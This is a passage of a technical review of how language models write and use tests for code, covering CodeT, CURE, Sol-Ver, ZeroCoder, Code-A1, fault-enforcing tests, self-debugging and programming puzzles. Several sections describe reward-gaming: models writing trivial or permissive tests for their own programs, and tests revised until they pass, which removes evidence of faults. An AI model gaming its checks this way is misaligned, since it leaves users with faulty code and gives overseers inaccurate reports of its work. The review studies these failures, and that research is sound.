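These studies all compare programs with programs, whereas CodeT also relies on agreement between programs and tests. The studies also count failures on the same input, but programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong answers. In the launch program, two programs that are wrong about the same condition must give the same answer, because the answer can only be yes or no. In a contest problem, two wrong programs may print different numbers, and comparing them would reveal a fault.

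A model could avoid the circle mistake in a test by choosing three points with an obvious answer, but if it misread the condition, the error would probably affect both the test and the program. The chance that a wrong program passes an invalid test, p00, matters for selection because a high value can make μ negative. Few experiments have directly measured whether this chance is higher when the same model writes both the program and the test.

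*On the risk of coding before testing* comes fairly close to testing this. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis collected faulty programs from five models and had each model write tests for its own faulty programs. Tests written in a new conversation, from the task description alone, detected about 25% of the faults. The researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to detect, so this low figure doesn't prove that the tests shared the programs' errors. They also didn't check the tests' expected outputs directly or have other models test the same programs.

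*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from specifications alone. It reports how often these suites passed a correct human program and how often they failed wrong programs that the same model had written:

| Model | Passed the correct human program | Failed the model's own wrong programs | Repositories with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
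| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

Fable 5's wrong programs passed its own test suites 87% of the time, but the correct human program passed them only 56% of the time. Shared errors would produce this pattern, and GPT-5.6 shows a weaker version of it. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite, with most of its wrong programs failing its suites. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the 13.0% rate at which Fable 5's wrong programs failed its suites runs from 1.0% to 28.9%. The two percentages for each model also come from different sets of repositories, since only some repositories had a wrong program to test.

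*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) made a more direct comparison by running every model's tests on every model's programs, using code that the models had repaired after a software library changed. On average, a model's tests accepted 16.1% of its own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models'. If models were especially likely to miss their own errors, the first figure should have been higher. The paper concludes that a model's ability to write good tests probably matters more than whether it also wrote the program.

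This average can hide cases where a model misunderstands the task. *Accepted but Wrong* also reports that a model that misreads a library's release note tends to write tests that agree with the misreading. On 23 tasks, tests written by the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 10 of its 76 wrong first repairs, while tests from a separate writer that had not seen the repairs accepted two. The separate writer may have been better at writing tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors.

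It is also unclear how much separation is enough. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that starting a new conversation helps only if the test writer does not receive the first model's interpretation through its code, notes or tests. Even then, two copies of one model share their training. The paper says experiments are needed to determine whether different models are necessary. Such experiments are easy to bias, and *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) warns that the software running a comparison can treat two models unequally even when no model judges the results.

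## CURE, where a model learns from running its programs against its tests

CURE uses the pass table to train a model to write better programs and tests, whereas CodeT and B4 choose among programs a model has already written and leave the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced CURE in the same 2025 paper as their theorem on μ.

### The training loop

CURE trains a single model, which writes programs in response to one prompt and tests in response to another. The training problems are about 4,500 of the easier ones from CodeContests, and each comes with supplied tests. For each problem, a training step goes as follows:

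1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The prompt for a test tells it to start from an input it can handle reliably, work out the output step by step, and change the input if it is unsure of the answer.
2. A computer runs every program on both the generated and the supplied tests, which fills the pass table.
3. Each program earns one point for every supplied test it passes. The generated tests do not affect this reward.
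4. Each generated test earns or loses points according to which programs pass it.
5. The training algorithm compares each program's reward with the average for programs on that problem, and each test's reward with the average for tests. It then adjusts the model to make the above-average ones more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model then writes new programs and tests, and the loop repeats. The mistakes that its tests have to catch change as its programs change. The two larger models in the study trained for 350 steps.

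CURE does not need reference programs, which take a lot of work to collect. The earlier *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also trained models to write both programs and tests, but it used a reference program for each problem to correct the tests' expected outputs. CURE does depend on the supplied tests, because it counts a program as correct only if it passes all of them.

### What a test earns

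CURE's reward for a generated test is the number of wrong programs that fail it, provided every correct program passes. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

In symbols, let W be the number of wrong programs and w the number of those that pass the test. Let a be 1 if every correct program passes the test and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

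R = aW - w

(The published formula multiplies over all the programs, which would make a zero whenever any program is wrong. The explanation beside it makes clear that only the correct programs count.)

Suppose the model has written eight programs, three correct and five wrong:

| Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | a | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
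| 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0 | -4 |

A test that every program passes gets no reward, because it doesn't help distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. The test in the last row is the most harmful, since it fails a correct program and passes four wrong ones. Dividing a test's reward by W gives an estimate of μ for that test. The estimate is 0.8 in the second row and -0.8 in the last.

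A simpler reward would give a test 1 point if every correct program passes it and 0 otherwise. The first three tests in the table would then earn the same reward, although one exposes all five wrong programs and another exposes none. Training would also favor easy tests, because the model is less likely to get their expected outputs wrong. For the maximum subarray sum, the test [5] → 5 is very unlikely to be wrong, but a program that wrongly returns 0 for every list of negative numbers passes it.

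Wang and colleagues tried the simpler reward on a model with 14 billion parameters. After 100 training steps, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests and 14.7% of the invalid ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward. By the formula for μ, CURE's reward lowers the break-even validity rate from about 20% to 13%. The simpler reward therefore produced tests that were more permissive but still useful. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect in a similar system. A small model rewarded only for valid tests ended up writing trivial ones, from which the program-writing model learned little.

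CURE's reward is only as reliable as the supplied tests it uses to sort programs into correct and wrong. Suppose one of the five wrong programs passes all the supplied tests, so that CURE counts four programs as correct and four as wrong. Only the three correct programs pass the best test in the table, so a program that CURE counts as correct now fails it, and the test's reward drops from 5 to 0. For a test that one of the other wrong programs also passes, the reward drops from 4 to -1. The model can therefore lose points for writing a test that catches a fault the supplied tests miss.

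### Better tests, slightly better programs

Wang and colleagues evaluated three models before and after training on five sets of problems. For the best-of-16 result, a model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the program that passes the most tests is its answer. These are averages over the five sets, calculated from the published results:

| Model | Valid tests | Single program correct | Best of 16 correct |
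|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

The tests improved much more than the programs. The largest change was on Codeforces problems, where the 14B model's validity rate rose from 20.7% to 82.3% and its best-of-16 result rose from 12.5% to 25.9%.

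Part of the best-of-16 gain comes from better programs, so the difference between the last two columns roughly measures what the tests contribute. Training raised this difference from 6.3 to 11.3 points for the 7B model, from 9.4 to 11.7 for the 14B model and hardly at all for Qwen3-4B. These increases are small compared with the rise in test validity. Many of the invalid tests probably did little harm before training, because wrong programs seldom passed them, and some of the new valid tests may be easy.

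Keeping the programs the same shows the effect of the tests more clearly. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 programs per problem and chose among them using its own tests, it solved 48.3% of the problems on average, compared with 53.8% using tests from the trained Qwen3-4B. The same change raised GPT-4.1-mini from 64.4% to 66.2%. The trained Qwen3-4B also wrote better tests than the untrained one in these comparisons, so the gain doesn't come only from using a different model.

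Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B for 150 steps with generated tests as the only source of reward. The trained Qwen3-4B wrote these tests, which replaced the supplied ones. Qwen2.5-14B's gains in test accuracy, code accuracy and best-of-16 accuracy were close to those of a copy trained with supplied tests.

This experiment shows that generated tests can be good enough to train on, but the model that wrote them had learned from supplied tests. It also wrote correct programs much more often than the model being trained, with a single attempt correct 64.9% of the time compared with 35.8%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can improve from its own tests alone, and Wang and colleagues leave training without any labelled data for future work.

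### Sol-Ver and pairs that agree

*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to train without supplied tests, called Sol-Ver. Llama 3.1 8B wrote roughly 103,000 problem descriptions, then several programs and tests for each. If at least one program passed all the tests for a problem, Sol-Ver treated that program and the tests as correct.

It first trained the model to imitate these agreeing pairs, then to prefer them to worse alternatives. The alternatives were programs that failed the tests and tests with a different expected output for the same input. The process ran three times, with the updated model writing new programs and tests each time.

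A pair can agree and still be wrong, like the doubling program and the test 3 → 6 in the square example. Sol-Ver would train the model to write both, and to prefer the expected output 6 to the correct answer, 9. Lin and colleagues use several safeguards against bad pairs:

- **Voting on outputs.** The model works out each expected output several times, with its reasoning, and Sol-Ver keeps the most common answer. On MBPP, this raised the share of test suites that the reference program passed from 18.6% to 31.4%.
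- **Covering the program.** Sol-Ver selects inputs that together run as many branches of the program as possible, a branch being one of the paths the program can take at a condition such as "if".
- **Varying the outputs.** The tests for a problem must have different expected outputs. Otherwise a program that always returns True could pass them all.
- **Requiring every test to pass.** In the first round, only 45% of the problems produced an agreeing pair. Accepting programs that passed just some of the tests doubled the amount of data but lowered accuracy on MBPP from 40.8% to 36.0%. A threshold of 75% did about as well as requiring every test.
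- **Using two test writers.** In the third round, a program had to pass tests from the models of both earlier rounds.

Most of these safeguards guard against occasional mistakes and easy tests. Voting removes a wrong output that the model gives occasionally, but keeps one it gives most of the time. The two test writers are successive versions of the same model, and combining them raised test accuracy on MBPP only from 51.0% to 51.1%.

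The model still corrected some of its mistakes. One task is to convert seconds to whole minutes. For an input of 3,781 seconds, the expected output was 3 in the first round, 61 in the second and 63, the right answer, in the third. The overall results also improved:

| Measure | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 38.6% → 41.0% | 18.2% → 27.2% |
| Correct expected outputs for supplied inputs | 42.7% → 51.8% | 20.1% → 41.5% |
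| Wrong programs that pass the generated tests | 12.8% → 9.6% | 20.8% → 18.6% |

The last row fell on both benchmarks, whereas it should have risen if programs and tests had drifted towards easy agreement. However, the wrong programs in this measurement came from the original model, so the results don't show whether the trained model's tests catch its own mistakes. The measurement could miss an error that programs and tests share, even if it became more common during training.

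### Training without supplied tests in 2026

The risk of easy agreement is greatest when a method trains the program writer and the test writer together without supplied tests. If programs earned points for passing tests and tests earned points when programs passed them, a model could collect every point with a test that asserts only that True is true. *ZeroCoder*, from April 2026, tries to prevent this by rewarding tests for killing mutants.

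At each training step, ZeroCoder has a model write eight programs and eight tests for a problem. A selection method, such as CodeT or B4, picks the group of programs most likely to be correct, and each program in that group earns 1 point while the others earn nothing. ZeroCoder then picks a program from the group at random and makes altered copies of it, called mutants. A test earns 1 point if the chosen program passes it, plus the share of mutants that fail it, multiplied by a weight. This weight rises from 1 to 1.5 during training so that the model first learns to write valid tests and then demanding ones.

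ZeroCoder also discards problems for which the programs and tests all behave too much alike. This leaves between about 1,000 and 1,400 of the 5,000 training problems, depending on the model. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without any supplied tests or reference programs, were as follows:

| Selection method in training | Valid tests, LiveCodeBench | Mutants killed per test, LiveCodeBench | Average code accuracy |
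|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.4% | 6.2% | 34.7% |
| Most passes | 74.1% | 18.9% | 35.1% |
| CodeT | 91.3% | 15.2% | 36.3% |
| B4, β0 = 10,000 | 75.2% | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| B4, β0 = 100,000 | 68.4% | 20.1% | 36.3% |

After training, an average test killed two to three times as many mutants as before, so the tests had not become easier. But in three of the four runs, a smaller share of the tests were valid. Both figures barely changed for Qwen3-4B, whose LiveCodeBench tests were already 99.4% valid and killed only 9.3% of the mutants on average.

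Training only the program writer lowered the 7B model's code accuracy. Accuracy fell to 32.9% when programs earned a reward for passing every test from the untrained test writer, and to 31.1% when the tests were a fixed set that the model had written before training. *ZeroCoder* suggests that, as the program writer improves, weak tests let a growing number of plausible but wrong programs earn the reward.

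The reward for killing mutants also seems to matter a good deal. When the researchers removed it from a version of ZeroCoder that uses ten labelled problems, the 7B model's code accuracy fell from 42.2% to 35.3%, almost back to where it started. The two smaller models lost 1.9 and 2.5 points. *ZeroCoder* suggests that trivial tests caused the drop. But the published results for this comparison average validity and mutation scores together, so they don't directly show that the tests became easier.

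A different kind of drift did appear, which *ZeroCoder* calls selector drift. The researchers measured the share of selected programs that failed the official tests, and this share fluctuated during training and sometimes rose. Such drift can occur when part of a selection method stays fixed while the model changes, as B4's priors do.

The version with ten labelled problems addresses this. Before each step, it tries 80 combinations of β0 and α on the ten problems and uses the one that most often selects a correct program. With this version, the 7B model reached 42.2% code accuracy, close to the 43.2% it reached when trained with reference programs and supplied tests for every problem. Adding the same ten problems as ordinary training examples, without adjusting the priors, gave at most 37.4%. Small differences between these runs may be noise. The B4 setting that reached 39.8% without any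 labels reached only 37.1% with the ten examples.

Rewarding tests for killing mutants doesn't prevent shared errors. Suppose the selected program doubles a number instead of squaring it. The test 3 → 6 earns a point because the program passes it. It also kills a mutant that triples the number and one that halves it, so it earns the full reward. Killing these mutants shows that the test is sensitive to changes in the selected program, but not that the program solves the right problem. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) recommends comparing the verdicts of generated tests with those of official tests, instead of looking only at how many problems the system solves.

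Other methods from 2026 limit what can drift during training. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes one that uses no expected outputs. The model writes the test inputs for each problem once, before training, and programs are then rewarded based on how their outputs on those inputs compare with one another. The inputs can't become easier during training, but the programs can still converge on the same wrong output.

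*BACE* (2026) searches for a correct program without training the model. It updates confidence estimates for programs and generated tests together, and uses anchor tests to keep both from drifting. When a program fails an anchor test, BACE also lowers the estimates for the generated tests that the program passed.

Code-A1 uses one model to write programs and another to write tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that a single model that can read its own programs will write trivial tests for them, because the reward its programs gain offsets the reward its tests lose. In Code-A1, the test-writing model reads each program and gets a higher reward when the program fails. A reference program checks the tests and corrects wrong expected outputs, so Code-A1 needs more human input than CURE does.

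With 7B models, Code-A1 reached an average code accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 70.4% for a single model that wrote both the programs and the tests. With 3B models, the figures were 66.2% and 64.7%. The single model wrote its tests without seeing the programs, so this comparison doesn't test the claim that a model would write easier tests for its own code.

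## Tests derived from the program they are meant to check

CodeT and CURE write their tests from a description of the problem, but programmers often give a model an existing program and ask it to write tests. If the program has a fault, the model may take the faulty behaviour as intended and write tests that require it.

### A leap-year function

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. A program that checks only "year % 4 == 0", where % gives the remainder after division, is wrong for three years in every 400 and right for every year from 1901 to 2099.

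Four tests of this function give the following results:

| Expected output for 1900 | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| leap year | pass | fail |
| whatever "year % 4 == 0" gives | pass | fail |
| either True or False | pass | pass |
| not a leap year | fail | pass |

The first test records the program's current behaviour. A model reads the program, works out that it returns True for 1900, and makes True the expected output.

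The second test recomputes the answer with the same logic as the faulty program, so it can't fail on that program for any year, and running it on ten thousand years would add nothing. Its mistake is also harder for a reviewer to catch, because the test contains only a formula that matches the program's, and not a claim that someone could look up, like the first test's claim about 1900.

The third test's condition is true but too weak, because both programs meet it. A test that expects 2024 to be a leap year has an exact expected output but is just as weak here, because the two programs differ only on years divisible by 100.

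Only the last test comes from the calendar rule, and only that test exposes the fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls such a test fault-revealing. It calls a test fault-enforcing if it passes on the faulty program and fails on the correct one, as the first two do.

### When current behaviour is worth recording

Recording a program's current behaviour helps detect later changes, which is the purpose of regression testing. Someone who wants to make the leap-year function faster could record its output for each of a few thousand years and check that the new version returns the same results. Any difference means the rewrite changed the function's behaviour, whether or not the old output was right.

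EvoSuite and Randoop, which generate tests without a language model, record a program's current outputs as the expected results. If a program wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, the recorded test for 1900 contains the same error. When someone corrects the program, that test fails on correct code, and the programmer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

### Do models follow the code or the intention?

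Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models on code from 24 Java projects. In one task, a model judged whether a given assertion was correct, and in another it wrote the assertion itself. For the first task, the researchers combined correct and faulty code with correct and wrong assertions so they could see whether a model's judgement followed the code or the intended behaviour.

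The models mostly followed the code, and their accuracy was below 50% in some settings. They were better at writing assertions than at judging them. Results were up to 15.4% better when the tests used names written by programmers instead of names generated by EvoSuite. A name like "centuryIsNotLeapYear" gives the model information about the intended behaviour that "test3" does not.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured how much faulty code lowers the accuracy of tests. They gave 11 models five kinds of prompt for 470 short Python tasks. The faulty programs were wrong solutions that models had written for the same tasks. These are averages over three benchmarks, some of them calculated from the published results:

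| What the model received | Valid tests | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Description only | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

Adding correct code to the description made almost no difference to validity, but adding faulty code lowered it by 25 points. If a programmer doesn't know whether the code is correct, showing it to the model could therefore lower validity substantially and is unlikely to raise it much. Correct code did help the tests detect more faults, but in practice the program being tested may be faulty.

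The models were less affected by faulty code they had written themselves. Replacing correct code with faulty code lowered validity by 8.5 points when the model had written both, compared with 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere. The smaller drop isn't necessarily reassuring, because a model may already make the same mistake when it works from the description, and seeing it again in its own code would then change little.

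For larger programs, Huang and colleagues started with 993 real faults but kept 41, because the models rarely wrote a valid test for the others. The generated test suites detected 13.5% of these 41 faults when the model had read the corrected code and 7.1% when it had read the faulty code.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen object that one measurement in the 2024 study treated every test that passes on faulty code as a sign that the code had misled the model. In their own data, 94% of such tests also passed on the corrected code. The leap-year test for 2024 would be one of these, and it doesn't enforce the fault.

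They therefore counted only fault-enforcing tests. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 Java methods with real faults, once from the faulty version and once from the corrected one:

| Code the model read | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The percentages are small because most tests never reach the fault. One Java method is supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if they are stored as different types. The faulty version returned false when comparing "abc" stored as two different types, and a model that had read that version wrote a test requiring false.

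Models that wrote many fault-revealing tests from corrected code also tended to write many fault-enforcing tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. A model that is good at working out what a program does can evidently reproduce the program's faults more faithfully, so better models will not necessarily solve this problem by themselves.

### Revising a test until it passes

Many test generators run a new test and ask the model to revise the test if it fails. This makes sense if the program is correct. If the program is faulty, the failure may be the only evidence of the fault, and revising the test removes that evidence.

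Charoosaei and colleagues examined this effect in 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They inserted small faults that the existing tests missed. For each faulty version, Claude Haiku 4.5 then had up to six turns to write a test that passed and ran the changed lines.

Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests were fault-enforcing and only 2.4% to 4.8% were fault-revealing. The researchers kept the fault-revealing tests only for the experiment. In ordinary use they would be lost, because generators of this kind discard a test that still fails after the last revision.

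In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault required some kind of error, so a reviewer might start with tests that require an ordinary call to fail.

The researchers then put each fault into later versions of the project and ran its test again. By the end, after up to 49 more pull requests, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their faults. Nearly all the rest left the study because programmers had rewritten the code containing the fault. This shows that such tests don't stop enforcing faults on their own, but not how long a real fault would last, since the researchers reinserted the fault each time and nobody was trying to find it. Programmers' own tests caught the fault in at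 least one later version in 36.3% of cases for SciPy, 7.6% for pandas and 6.1% for Qiskit.

### Debugging with generated tests

Mistakes can also pass from a test into a program. In self-debugging, a model writes a program and some tests, runs them, and revises the program if any test fails. An invalid test can therefore lead the model to break a correct program. For example, if the leap-year function follows the full rule but a test wrongly expects 1900 to be a leap year, the easiest way to pass the test is to delete the exception for century years.

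Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, tried this with four models, each of which wrote ten tests per problem. The table shows the share of HumanEval+ problems solved after two rounds of revision. For the two columns with tests, the model saw a failed test's input and expected output, along with the program's actual output.

| Model | First program | Revised with supplied tests | Revised with its own tests | Revised with an execution trace |
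|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Every model's programs improved when it revised them using supplied tests, but got worse when it used tests it had written itself. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs for HumanEval were correct, but it got all of them right for only 59% of the problems. Since one failed test is enough to start a revision, a fairly small share of invalid tests can affect many programs.

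GPT-4o's first programs show the bias clearly. On HumanEval, 43.3% of them failed at least one generated test, but about three quarters of the failing programs were correct. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, 84.2% failed, and only about 38% of those were correct. A failed test was therefore better evidence of a faulty program on the harder problems, mainly because more of the programs were wrong.

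GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 49.1% on LiveCodeBench after two rounds in which it was told only that its program had failed. None of the other three models improved overall. Adding details of the failure often made results worse, because an invalid test then gave the model a wrong answer to aim for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 55.8% on LiveCodeBench without the details and fell to 49.3% with them.

The last column of the table shows an alternative that uses the generated inputs but not the expected outputs. The model receives an execution trace, which lists the values of the program's variables at each stage, and must judge whether those values make sense without being told whether the program passed. The traces raised all four models' results on LiveCodeBench by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Each 0.6-point gain on HumanEval+ is a single problem, so the main advantage of traces is that they do less harm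 than feedback based on the expected outputs.

### Tests that coding agents write while fixing bugs

These were models from 2024 working on short functions. Newer coding agents write and run tests without being told to while they repair large projects. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this helps, using 5,000 attempts at the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

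Writing more tests did not go with solving more tasks. GPT-5.2 created a test file in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. But these models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, before → after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
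| GPT-5.2 | write a test file | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test file | 371 → 366 | -3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no new tests | 317 → 304 | -49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no new tests | 300 → 291 | -32.9% |

None of the differences in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, though it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved.

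The experiment doesn't rule out that the tests helped. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% interval for the effect of dropping them runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so dropping them could have done noticeable harm. Each model also tried each task only once per instruction, some comparisons used different versions of the agent software, and agents without new test files could still run the project's existing tests. The results do show that the tests used a lot of resources, at least for the two models that stopped writing them.

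Many of the files were also not tests in the usual sense. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of five assertions and 20 statements that printed a value. Like an execution trace, a printed value shows the agent what the program did without comparing it with an expected output. It can't raise a false alarm, though the agent may still misjudge what it sees.

*REAgent* (2026) reports a more favourable result for imperfect tests, which substantially improved its agent's work. The agent's tests counted as correct if they reproduced the original bug and passed after the official fix, and if its tests of existing behaviour passed both before and after the fix. Plain prompting produced correct tests in 12.97% of cases, and the full method did so in 23% to 46%. The two findings are compatible, because test quality is critical to *REAgent*'s method, while Chen, Peng and colleagues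 changed only whether a simple agent wrote tests.

### Keeping the code away from the test writer

*On the risk of coding before testing* reports that a model that reads a faulty program tends to copy its faults into the tests. Charoosaei and colleagues cite a follow-up to the 2024 study of Java assertions in which tests detected about 14% of faults when they were written from faulty code, compared with 25% otherwise. The most direct remedy is to write the tests before the program, since a model can't copy faults from code that doesn't exist yet. If the program already exists, hiding it from the model has a similar effect.

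Hiding the code is harder if there is no description. Zhao and colleagues had the model write one from the faulty code and then write tests from this description alone. It still saw the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding class. They compared several versions of the procedure:

| What the test writer received | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests | Methods whose fault was found, out of 318 |
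|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Faulty code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Description written after looking for faults | 1.91% | 4.98% | 87 |

Adding the description barely helped while the code was still in view. When told to look for faults and then write tests, again with the code in view, the model found the faults in only 54 methods. The code therefore had to be removed, but the model also needed some other account of the intended behaviour.

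A description of faulty code can repeat the fault. Two people checked the 318 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after looking for faults. They judged that 198 described the correct behaviour and 48 preserved the fault. Half of those 48 led to at least one test that enforced the fault, compared with 19 of the other 270. Looking for faults also led the model to describe some that did not exist, and the share of tests that failed on both the faulty and correct versions of the code rose from about 16% to 18%.

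Advocates of test-driven development also recommend seeing each test fail before writing the code that makes it pass. Suppose the leap-year function still checks only divisibility by four, and the next step is to add the rule for centuries. A test that expects 1900 not to be a leap year fails, which shows that the new code is needed. If the model instead writes a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year, the test passes at once, which is a warning sign. This precaution works only if someone looks at why the test failed and checks that the model didn't change the test to make it pass.

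A programmer can check a test of a finished program by breaking the program on purpose, confirming that the test fails and then undoing the change. This catches only one of the three faults in the leap-year tests. If the function is changed to return False for every year, the test that accepts either True or False still passes, which shows that it is too weak. The test that records 1900 as a leap year and the test that recomputes the remainder both fail, so they would seem to be good tests, and finding their faults requires checking them against the calendar rule.

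Expected outputs can be wrong even when they are derived from a written specification. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that generated test suites improved when their expected outputs came from written specifications, but still detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the researchers supplied inputs that triggered those faults. A correct expected output for such an input would always expose the fault, so most of the remaining difficulty was probably in working out the correct output.

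## Models that write new problems with examples and counterexamples

Most of the methods so far start with a problem that people wrote. In the third job, the model also writes the problem, so no supplied test or reference program can settle a disagreement. If the model described the problem in English, it would also have to write tests, which could contain the usual errors. Programming puzzles avoid this by using the checker as the problem statement.

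### Problems that contain their own checker

*Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) defines a puzzle as a short Python function that takes a possible answer and returns True if the answer is acceptable. In one of the simplest puzzles, the function reverses the answer, adds "world" to the end, and checks whether the result is "Hello world". The correct answer is " olleH", with a space at the start. Without the space, the result would be "Helloworld" and the function would return False.

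A puzzle consists of a checking function f and an input x. An answer y is valid if f(y, x) is true and the function finishes within a time limit. A puzzle is therefore a test case that uses code to check an answer instead of comparing it with one expected output. It can have many valid answers, and its author doesn't need to know any of them. P3, the collection that Schuster and colleagues published, includes unsolved problems in mathematics.

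Some problems don't fit this format well because it is easy for a function to check that an answer is valid, such as a route through a network, but not that it is the best one, such as the shortest route. For such problems, Schuster and colleagues found the best value themselves and wrote it into the puzzle as a limit that the answer must meet. This requires someone to solve the problem before posing it, which other puzzles don't.

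### Training a model on its own puzzles

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had models write puzzles and learn from solving them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a random selection of human-written puzzles, without answers, and writes more. A filter removes duplicates, invalid code and puzzles with trivial answers. If the answer must be a whole number, for example, the filter tries every number from -10 to 100.
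2. The model writes 128 programs for each remaining puzzle, each meant to produce a valid answer.
3. Python runs the programs with a one-second limit, and the researchers keep up to eight correct ones per puzzle, preferring the shortest.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on the solved puzzles and their solutions. The process then repeats.

They tried this with three small open models called GPT-Neo. They also had Codex, a much larger OpenAI model, write puzzles and solutions for the GPT-Neo models to learn from, since they could not fine-tune Codex itself. The table shows how many of 228 human-written test puzzles the largest GPT-Neo model, with 2.7 billion parameters, solved in at least one of 100 attempts:

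| Training data | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 correct solutions to human-written puzzles | 10.5% |
| 1 million correct solutions from the smallest GPT-Neo | 15.4% |
| 1 million correct solutions from the model itself | 20.6% |
| 1 million unchecked solutions from Codex | 21.5% |
| 1 million correct solutions from Codex | 38.2% |

Learning from puzzles it had written nearly tripled the model's score. Most of the gain came from the first round, which used only 25,000 solutions. The researchers stopped after the second round because a million more solutions added little.

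The last two rows suggest that checking the solutions matters a lot, but they don't isolate the effect of correctness. Discarding wrong solutions also removed every puzzle that Codex failed to solve, and those puzzles tend to be longer. So the checked data contained easier puzzles as well as better answers.

### What a solved puzzle guarantees

When Python returns True, the answer satisfies the function. This is a stronger guarantee than CodeT's or Sol-Ver's, because there is no expected output that could be wrong. It doesn't show whether the puzzle is hard or new, or whether it means what its text suggests.

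One of Codex's puzzles is to find the number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added to it. The answer, 124,653, is outside the range covered by the filter, so the puzzle counts as non-trivial, although it takes only one subtraction. For another puzzle, Codex copied a human-written one about choosing postage stamps and changed only the list of available stamps. Such close copies were rare. A more sophisticated puzzle was equivalent to an exercise on a programming website, and Haluptzok and colleagues could not determine how the model produced it.

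A puzzle's text can also be misleading. One puzzle asks for triangles and has a value called "side", set to 5, but the function requires the three sides to add up to 5, so the value is the perimeter. The function accepts sides of 2, 2 and 1, which form a triangle, but it also accepts 5, 0 and 0, because it never checks that the sides can form one. Someone who wanted triangles would call this a faulty specification, but a model can still practise on the puzzle because the function defines what counts as correct.

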